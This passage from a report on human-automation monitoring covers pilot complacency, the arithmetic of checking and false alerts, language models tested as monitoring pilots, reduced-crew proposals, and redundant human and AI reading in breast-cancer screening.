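The meta-analysis of 18 experiments discussed earlier measured how these problems change with the amount of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, and correlated that ranking with the results using Kendall's tau. A positive tau means the measure rose with more automation, and a negative tau means it fell.

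| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 (not significant) |

The correlations were stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action. They were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure seems to come from only two experiments, so it is weak evidence for a sharp divide between these two kinds of automation.

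Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far they move, so an experiment in which people did slightly worse can count as much as one in which they did terribly. The figure for breakdowns also measures how well people did the job by hand once the automation had stopped, so it is more relevant to recovering from a failure than to noticing a subtle error. Most of the experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones, not just larger. The general direction of the results agrees with the other evidence, but designers should not use them to estimate a failure rate.

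### Is sparse checking a lapse or good sense?

Complacency means checking automation less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A missed error doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides attention well will sometimes be looking elsewhere. A researcher has to establish how often a person should have checked before calling that person complacent.

Participants in the 1992 experiment were arguably following instructions. The researchers told them that the gauges were automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel, although they also had to supervise the automation. A missed malfunction did no lasting harm, since it corrected itself within ten seconds.

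Skitka's students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 83.68 without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. If every error matters equally, they were better off relying on the aid. The advantage disappears if an error on those 12 events is about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others, and in aviation an unnoticed failure can easily be that much worse than a routine slip.

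The 1992 results are also good evidence of a lapse in checking. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, detection rates did not differ significantly whether the routine left them seven malfunctions per block or two. Someone allocating attention sensibly should have looked more often when there was more to catch. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed a modest difference. But people whose automation varied in reliability, under the same instructions, caught many more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. The extra checking apparently interfered little with their other tasks, so the people with constant reliability could have checked more too.

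#### When a look is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how rare a failure must be before a look stops being worthwhile. Looking pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an uncorrected failure is present at that moment, *d* is the chance that the person recognises it on looking, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of taking attention away from something else.

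Suppose the harm from a missed failure is 5,000 times the burden of a glance at the mode display, and the pilot recognises 80% of failures on looking. The glance is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that a failure is present, is more than 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 1 in 4,000. If a failure can do its damage 90 seconds after it starts, *p* reaches 1 in 4,000 when there is one failure every 4,000 × 90 seconds, or 100 hours. This assumes that the pilot's glances are more than 90 seconds apart, since otherwise an earlier glance would usually have caught the failure.

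If the failure happens only once in 1,000 hours, the same glance isn't worth the attention by this calculation, unless the loss from a missed failure exceeds 50,000 units. Since the loss could be an airliner, this favours frequent checks even of very reliable automation. But a pilot has many things to check. At two seconds a glance, looking at 45 items every 90 seconds would leave no time for anything else.

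The calculation also gives pilots some justification for neglecting a display that is hard to understand. If they recognise only 40% of failures when they look, each glance is worth half as much, and the failure has to occur at least once every 50 hours to justify it. Making the display easier to understand therefore gives pilots more reason to look and helps them recognise more failures when they do.

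### Keeping the person in part of the task

Leaving some of the work to the person is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University had 24 cadet pilots make three cruise flights in an Airbus A320 simulator. One flight was fully automated, one was manual, and in one the pilots switched off the auto-thrust and controlled engine power themselves. With the auto-thrust off, the cadets reacted significantly faster than on the automated flight, and recordings of their brain activity indicated more concentration and less drowsiness. Their workload did not rise significantly. However, a quick reaction is useful only if the pilot also recognises the problem, and cadets may respond differently from pilots with thousands of hours in cruise.

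Adjusting the power by hand can also reveal a fault directly. The Delft aircraft had no automatic throttle, so its pilots had to manage their speed even with the autopilot on. Five of them first noticed the failing engine because the speed was dropping.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them than when it did everything. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber found that people performed best in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but recovered worse when it failed.

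Working manually helps people notice some kinds of problems but not others. Van den Eijkel and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which people who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in its behaviour faster than passive observers did. But in simulators of large jets, passive monitors noticed departures from heading and pitch faster than active pilots did, possibly because flying took up so much of the pilots' attention. Leaving the pilot a modest part of the job that gives some feel for the aircraft makes more sense than handing back the whole job.

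Another option is to return a task to the person for short periods. The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which 24 young adults did a task by hand, left it to automation for ten minutes and then took it back. They did not perform significantly worse afterwards. But ten minutes is much shorter than an ocean crossing, and the researchers cautioned that longer periods of automation might have other effects.

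### Displays that show what the machine intends

A display can show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on such displays, about half of them in military settings. People generally understood the situation better and performed better with the extra information, although results varied between tasks. The review found these benefits, without added workload, for people who responded to a machine's proposals or supervised machines they could direct. It did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored, the job in which attention fades most easily.

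A display of intentions also has to keep working when the machine fails. In the surveillance experiment, the automated pilot's calculation had no solution, but the analysts saw no sign of that. A message that the avoidance function had stopped would have spared them from having to infer it from the aircraft's path.

### Training with failures and habits of checking

If people stop checking automation because it performs steadily, trainers can let them experience failures. In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability kept checking it throughout. No airline would make its autopilot less reliable to keep pilots checking, but a simulator can expose them to failures safely. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly.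 The analysts on the surveillance aircraft also said they trusted the automated pilot less after it failed, but the researchers did not measure whether they watched it more closely.

Simply telling pilots that they are accountable seems to have less effect. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, trying to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

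Many pilots have also developed their own habits. For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline. In their comments, some said they announced each mode change aloud so that the other pilot would look too, and some said they chose simpler modes that required more of their attention. One treated the automation "like a bad copilot" while it changed modes. About 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. The survey did not measure whether these pilots caught more errors. Announcing a mode change at least forces a pilot to read the display. A simulator study like the one on the 747 could test whether pilots who do this also understand what they read.

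## What happens when the machine checks the person?

Airliners already carry machines that check their pilots, such as the terrain alarm and an alarm that sounds if the pilots begin a take-off with the flaps in the wrong position. Rank can keep a first officer from challenging a captain, but it has no effect on a warning system. However, the system can detect only errors that its designers could define, and the pilots may not believe its warnings.

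### What a machine needs in order to notice an error

To check the pilots, a machine needs the aircraft's actual state, its intended state, and a threshold for how much the two may differ before it issues a warning. Suppose a controller clears a flight down to 8,000 feet and the aircraft descends through 7,900. The machine can read the actual altitude from the altimeter, and the intended altitude from the clearance if the controller sent it as a digital message. With a 100-foot threshold, the machine warns the pilots early, but it also warns them whenever turbulence bounces the aircraft around. Raising the threshold to 500 feet reduces needless warnings, but by the time the machine warns the pilots, the aircraft has used up half of the usual 1,000-foot gap to the traffic below.

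The threshold can also be a length of time. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental assistant for preflight checks in a virtual-reality cockpit. It gives guidance on the current step if the pilot makes an error or does nothing for 20 seconds, and it adjusts the form of the guidance to the pilot's brain activity. In a trial, eight licensed pilots finished sooner with it than in the comparison conditions. The intended state was easy to establish because a preflight checklist fixes what comes next. Even so, a pilot who stops for 20 seconds to investigate an odd reading gets the same prompt as one who has forgotten the next step.

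### Why intent is the hard part

Instruments measure the actual state, and designers choose the threshold, but often only the pilot knows the intended state. In a 2013 rule on flight-deck design, the FAA described human error as generally "a deviation from what is considered correct in some context". A machine therefore needs information about that context to recognize an error.

Suppose one pilot turns 20 degrees off the planned route to avoid a thunderstorm, and another makes the same turn after entering the wrong heading. Both aircraft fly the same track, so a machine that compares the track with the route will flag both pilots or neither. Weather radar data would help the machine recognize that the first turn was justified, but the machine would also accept a wrong heading that happened to lead away from a storm.

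Every source of intent has a similar weakness:

| What the machine compares the flight with | Error it could catch | Deliberate action it could wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's clearance | Descending below the cleared altitude | An emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure |
| The route in the flight computer | Turning to the wrong heading | A turn around a storm |
| The checklist | Skipping a step | Leaving out a step that would make the situation worse |
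| A stored map of the ground | Descending towards a mountain | Landing at an airfield missing from the map |

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study at Cranfield University in which one pilot wanted to overrule a recommended engine shutdown and leave the engine running. A machine that treated the checklist as the intended state would count this as an error, although a captain is entitled to make that decision.

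A machine can also miss an error if its information about the crew's intent is wrong. If a pilot enters the wrong destination in the flight computer, the aircraft follows the stored route, and a machine that compares the aircraft's path with that route detects no difference. A second pilot who remembers the plan might notice the mistake.

Terrain warnings mostly avoid the problem because pilots don't normally intend to fly into a mountain. The exception is landing, when they descend to the ground on purpose, so designers account for where the runways are and whether the landing gear and flaps are down. Few other errors are so easy to distinguish from normal flying.

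Pilots could also tell the machine what they intend, for instance by entering a reason for each departure from the route. But this gives them another task, and they are most likely to depart from the plan when they are already busy.

### Why most of the alerts can be false

Even a very accurate checker can be wrong most of the time it speaks up, because errors are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is an error, and the checker catches 99% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. Over 100,000 actions, the results are:

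| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are right, or about 9%. In general, if *e* is the share of actions that are errors, *h* the share of errors that the checker catches and *f* the share of correct actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *eh* ÷ (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

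Catching more errors hardly raises the share of alerts that are correct. A checker that caught all 100 errors would be right in 9.1% of its alerts. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of correct actions instead of 1%, the share would rise to about half.

Alerts are also less likely to be right when the pilots are more careful, so careful pilots have less reason to believe them. With the original checker, about half of the alerts would be right for pilots who made an error in one action out of 100, but only about 1% would be right for pilots who made one in 10,000.

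These figures assume that false alerts are spread evenly across all correct actions. In practice, they probably cluster in unusual situations, where pilots have good reasons to depart from standard procedure and the least time to deal with an unnecessary warning.

### How pilots respond to warnings

If one alert in 11 is right, ignoring them all is still a poor policy. As with a glance at the mode display, a quick look at the altimeter is worthwhile if the harm it could prevent is more than about 11 times as great as the effort of looking. Abandoning a landing after every alert would be much harder to justify. It is usually sensible to check an alert from this kind of checker before acting on it.

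A terrain warning may leave no time to investigate first. Crews have to climb and investigate afterward, so they need a system that gives far fewer false alerts.

A warning can fail because the crew doesn't believe it. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain system had issued a warning to pull up 38 seconds before the impact. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain switched the system off because he assumed its database was at fault. Their simulation indicated that the crew might have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

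Pilots can also take a warning seriously but misunderstand it. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurisation set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurise properly. A horn warned of the low cabin pressure as the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, but it did not indicate what the crew had set wrong. The same horn also warned of incorrect take-off settings, and the Greek investigators concluded that the pilots mistook it for that warning. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

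By contrast, the captain of the Boeing 777 described earlier had not answered the first officer's question but began to climb after the "PULL UP" warning. These cases don't show how often crews respond correctly, because a flight that lands safely after the crew obeys a warning gets much less attention than a crash.

More warnings can also make each one harder to interpret. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, point out that manufacturers added traffic and terrain warnings to existing cockpits without properly integrating them with the older alerts, which can overload a busy pilot. The European regulator, EASA, has added a task to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) to make large aeroplanes already in service meet the current standard for crew alerts as far as possible.

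### Language models as the monitoring pilot

Language models could in principle watch for a wider range of errors than a fixed warning system, because they can interpret situations that nobody has written a rule for. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the role of pilot monitoring during emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The 73 tasks include restarting an engine, dealing with an electrical fire and lowering the landing gear when the normal system fails. The models could read instruments and operate switches, and the simulated fire went out only if they took the necessary steps.

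A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal without breaking any of the task's safety rules, a condition Yuan and colleagues call a safety gate. For example, a model that restores electrical power before a fire is out fails the task, even if it switches the power off afterwards. The 73 tasks contain 259 safety rules, which the researchers took from the aircraft's handbooks.

Each model attempted every task three times. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded most often, in 72.6% of its runs, and the weakest model succeeded in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in 2.7% of its runs, so most of its failures were incomplete jobs. These scores are for models available by early September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

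Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the most important results but left something else undone. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on all three attempts in only 53.4% of the tasks, and most models often left out steps they had carried out in another attempt at the same task. Such inconsistency would be a serious weakness in a checker, because pilots could not learn which errors it would miss and watch for those themselves. In one run, a model treated an active electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out, a mistake a person might also make.

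The benchmark mainly tests whether the models can carry out emergency procedures, despite the role it gives them. The pilot flying is a script that gives one instruction at the start and never intervenes again. Some tasks begin with a switch in the wrong position, so the models must find existing faults. But the scripted pilot never makes a mistake during a run or departs from the procedure for a good reason. The scores therefore don't show what share of a pilot's errors a model catches or what share of correct actions it flags, and the false-alert calculation needs both.

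The test was also harder than real work in one respect, because the models had no access to the emergency checklists. A fairer test of monitoring would give the model the checklist and pair it with a pilot who sometimes makes mistakes and sometimes deviates on purpose.

### An assistant that did the checklist

The Cranfield study used real pilots, but its assistant acted more than it checked. Saunders and colleagues recruited four pilots (two military, one commercial and test, and one private) with an average of about 5,500 flying hours. Each flew a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if the other pilot had become incapacitated. During the cruise, the oil in one engine overheated, and the assistant began working through the shutdown checklist. Before each action, it displayed a countdown, usually of five to ten seconds, to give the pilot time to cancel the action. The pilot was in the seat and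 could watch in half the scenarios, but was out of the seat in the rest and had to work out what the assistant had done.

The pilots generally liked having less checklist work, but they missed the second pilot's checks. One complained that "no one is cross checking". In a normal crew, one pilot puts a hand on a critical switch and the other confirms it is the right one before anyone moves it. Saunders and colleagues found that a pilot flying alone had to watch the assistant in case it shut down the wrong engine, which took attention away from flying the aircraft, planning a diversion and talking to the controller.

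Changing the countdown would not have solved this. One pilot found the checklist moved on too quickly to follow, while another said longer delays would draw attention to the countdown and away from almost everything else. The assistant also did not set enough thrust on the good engine before shutting down the other, so the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude.

The evidence comes from interviews with four people who had helped design the assistant, and the researchers did not count the pilots' or the assistant's errors. The interviews are still useful because they show that the design left out a check on the remaining pilot's decisions. The assistant only took over the second pilot's tasks, which gave the remaining pilot more to monitor.

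### Can a machine replace the second pilot's checks?

Airliners once had up to five crew members on the flight deck, and technology has reduced that number to two. Some manufacturers want to reduce it further. One proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, would have one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Another, called single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

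Supporters expect savings from needing fewer pilots, and Xu and colleagues also mention smaller, lighter cockpits and fewer disagreements between pilots. The trade publication AviTrader reported the argument that the most advanced airliners, such as the Airbus A350, are suitable for solo flying while cruising because they exceed the minimum safety standards. The second pilot's checks would pass to better automation, sensors that detect when the pilot is unwell, and possibly staff on the ground.

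EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to examine whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives some evidence that favours the supporters. In one simulator experiment, pilots flying alone in the cruise rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted solo period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test how a lone pilot would cope.

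European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposed solo periods would last two hours or more, and 80% of the crews in the experiment reported high fatigue during them. Some pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

#### Checks that a machine cannot yet make

Rutten and colleagues expect that an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but found that current technology could not check every task and decision. In another of the simulator experiments, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together. A machine might have detected an obvious problem such as a short runway, but it would have difficulty assessing whether the pilot had weighed the passenger's condition, the weather and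 the hospitals sensibly. This single case doesn't show how often a second pilot would catch such a mistake.

A machine could also check whether the pilot flying is still fit to fly. A human colleague may notice sweating, closing eyes or strange inputs, and can ask the pilot a question. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as another person can. Eye-trackers may be unreliable in some light or through sunglasses, and pilots may reject wearable sensors. A machine could also watch for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods during cruise.

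False alarms make checking for incapacitation especially difficult because it is so rare. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one assessment in a million. If the machine detects every case but also raises a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments, only about 1% of its alarms will be genuine, and the rest will wake the resting pilot needlessly. Drowsiness is far more common, so an alarm for drowsiness would be genuine more often.

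Cabin crew visits to the cockpit every 15 minutes would help, but a pilot could be incapacitated for most of that time before anyone noticed, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. An EASA safety bulletin warns that incapacitation of a lone pilot has led to long periods of unmonitored flight, even in aircraft with modern equipment. A medical article, *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), says that sensors for detecting incapacitation are either too unreliable or do not exist.

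#### What the regulators decided

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This is weaker than a finding that solo flying is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of several planned systems, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, goes further. In a paper for the UN's aviation agency, it argues that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot replace one of the pilots without reducing safety. The EASA study supports this for current cockpits but can't rule out that better equipment will change that conclusion. Both sides have interests at stake, since the unions represent pilots whose jobs could disappear and the manufacturers would sell the new aircraft.

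EASA accepted that the safety case for smaller crews had not been made for current cockpits. It listed cross-checks, incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep and toilet breaks as the main problems. It is now concentrating its rulemaking on "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology first proves beneficial on those flights. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that a decision on smaller crews is unlikely before the end of the decade. ALPA, the US pilots' union, warns in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not gone away.

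In September 2026, the US FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone. The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions. Industry groups have asked the FAA to publish its data, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). The Citations are older aircraft without the monitoring systems that manufacturers propose for airliners, so the decision is poor evidence about whether those systems would work.

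EASA's approach could produce better evidence. With two pilots on board, an airline could run a machine checker and record every alert without showing it to the crew. Researchers could then compare the alerts with the errors the second pilot caught, and ask the crew which of the flagged actions were deliberate. That would give them the checker's catch rate and false-alert rate on real flights before anyone removed the second pilot.

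## Does a second checker catch more errors?

A second pilot or a warning system adds safety only by catching errors that would otherwise get through. Suppose two checkers inspect the same work and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker also misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If the second checker instead misses half of the errors that got past the first, they miss 5%. If the first checker also relaxes because someone else will look, and misses 20% of the errors, the pair misses 10%, the same as one careful person working alone.

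In general,

share of errors that both miss = *m* × *c*

where *m* is the share that the first checker misses and *c* is the share of those that the second checker misses too.

Shared blind spots raise *c*. Suppose neither checker can see 5% of the errors, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each then misses about 10% of all errors, and the two together miss about 5.3% of all errors. A third checker with the same blind spot would only bring this down to about 5.0%, so it would be better to add a different kind of checker.

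People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone, which psychologists call social loafing. This can raise both *m* and *c*. The remedy here is to change how the checkers share the work.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 1% of correct items, and either can raise a flag, the pair may wrongly flag nearly 2%.

### Crews and individuals

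People working alone often miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. Skitka tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews on the same kind of simulated flying task as in the experiment described earlier. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. In each crew, one student tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

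On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people had checked independently, each as attentive as a person working alone, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times out of six. An improvement that large would probably have been detectable with 48 crews. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, concluded that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

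The student experiment doesn't show why the second person failed to help. Both students relied on the same aid, so its silence could mislead them both. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem could not press the button and had to tell the pilot in time.

A partner was more useful in an experiment without an automated aid. Stasch, Mack and Hilla (2025), in *Always in (partner) action?*, analysed results from 38 people, nearly all German officer cadets, who had to steer, watch gauges, respond to radio messages and manage fuel at the same time. The researchers told them to put steering first in some blocks and to attend to all four tasks equally in others, which was meant to produce a "stable" and a "flexible" mental state respectively. Everyone worked alone first and with a partner later. The partners steered together, but only one could operate the other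 three tasks, and the other could help with those only by speaking.

Having a partner improved steering only in the flexible state. In the stable state, participants already steered well on their own, and the partner mainly helped with the tasks they had been neglecting. Participants in the stable state missed 4.6 fewer gauge events per block on average with a partner, compared with 2.1 fewer in the flexible state. A second person apparently helps most with the tasks the first is paying least attention to. However, the session with a partner always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Stasch and colleagues measured how well the pairs did the tasks, not how many of each other's errors they caught.

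### Inspecting what a robot has already inspected

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people make less effort when the first checker is a machine. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected their boards and put red marks around the defects it found, but the researchers had placed the marks. The robot appeared to find every defect in the first three quarters of the session but to miss five of the 24 in the last quarter.

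Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3, so the share missed rose from about 15% to 34%. Both groups spent about as long on each image and examined about as much of it, so timing the inspections would not have revealed the problem. The students paired with the robot searched as much but seem to have taken in less of what they saw, like the pilots who looked at a mode display without understanding what it meant.

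Adding the robot still reduced the number of missed defects. It missed 5 of the 96 defects, or 5.2%, and the students then missed 34% of those. If the students accepted all the robot's correct marks, the team missed 1.8% of all defects, compared with about 20% for students working alone. The team would have missed about 0.8% if the robot had not affected the students' attention, so reduced attention more than doubled the team's misses.

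These figures come from only five missed defects in a session of about 90 minutes. The researchers also chose which defects the robot would miss. A real inspection system would probably miss the faint or unusual ones, which people also find hard to spot, so a real team might gain less.

#### When inspectors can see each other's marks

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested how much it matters whether the second inspector can see the first one's results. Participants searched simulated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for a letter E hidden in visual noise. In one experiment with 60 people, some worked alone and others believed they were first or second in a pair. Pair members could not see each other's marks, an arrangement called blinding.

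People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Two independent people with that detection rate would find about 64% between them. The pairs found 71%, partly because their members did slightly better individually than people working alone, although that difference was not significant. There was no sign of social loafing, and the two members' misses were close to independent. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

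In another experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks from a partner who seemed highly reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. The second inspectors also rated their effort somewhat lower relative to working alone, which suggests they may have deliberately treated the job as a quick check. But they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone, who spent 7.6 seconds. In the last quarter, when the marks stopped, pairs found 6.1 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.2.

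Social loafing can be much worse when people have other work. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people verified automated decisions in a chemical-plant task. Pairs did not check significantly more decisions than individuals, even when every decision checked by at least one member was counted.

### Where to put AI in breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening offers a much larger test. Many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, and researchers have tried AI at different points in the process:

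| Role of the AI | When radiologists see its result | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | After they have given their own opinions | Each reading checks the other |
| Triage | Before or during reading | The radiologist checks the AI |
| Safety net | After judging the mammogram normal | The AI checks the radiologist |

#### A separate reader

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion, even if the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests. This arrangement saves one of the two human readings, but the AI and the remaining radiologist may miss the same cancers.

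*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives some idea of how large that overlap is. It reports how Google's mammography AI performed on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54% of all the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. But it detected only 25% of the interval cancers, which the human readers had not detected at screening and doctors diagnosed before the next round.

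Some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no reader could have found them. The AI still caught a quarter of them. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, however, they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a case because the new images differed from the earlier ones.

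A much larger trial is now testing whether AI can replace the second reader. It will include 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

#### Triage in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram before anyone read it. Mammograms with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes MASAI stronger evidence than a study in which radiologists choose when to use AI.

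Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

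The interval cancers are the best measure of what both human and machine missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is a 12% reduction, according to ecancer, but the margin of error ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was not appreciably worse by this measure, but it does not show that it was better.

Triage saved work because most women had low or intermediate scores and needed only one reading. The extra detection could have come from the AI's help with suspicious areas, from concentrating the radiologists' attention on high-risk cases, or from both. The trial tested the two together, so it can't separate their effects. Triage also creates a new risk, because if the AI gives a cancer too low a score, only one person instead of two has a chance to notice the mistake.

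#### A tag and a safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), used AI both before and after the radiologist's judgement. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. In the AI group, one or both of the usual two radiologists used the system. The system tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious ones, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

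After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same number of women. Most of the gain probably came from the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0.

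Only about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, but the radiologists filtered the alerts well enough that more than a third of the resulting recalls led to one. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts they rejected also pointed to cancers, but follow-up over two to three years should show this.

The safety net may also lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous. Overall, radiologists found 1.4 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

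The "normal" tag mostly saved time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving tagged examinations unread would reduce the reading workload by 56.7%, and that the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, even though those 20 cancers would be missed.

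Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI system, so the study was not a randomised trial. Some preferred to use it for the tagged cases and switch to other software for the rest. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this, and several other methods supported their result, but MASAI is the more reliable test of whether AI improves screening.

### Why the order matters

A radiologist who sees the AI's "normal" tag before reading a mammogram is no longer an independent check on the AI. Suppose the AI wrongly tags 100 cancers as normal, and a radiologist who hasn't seen the tags would notice 80 of them. If seeing the tags makes the radiologist search less carefully and notice only 60, the number that both miss doubles from 20 to 40. The circuit-board experiment found an increase of about that size.

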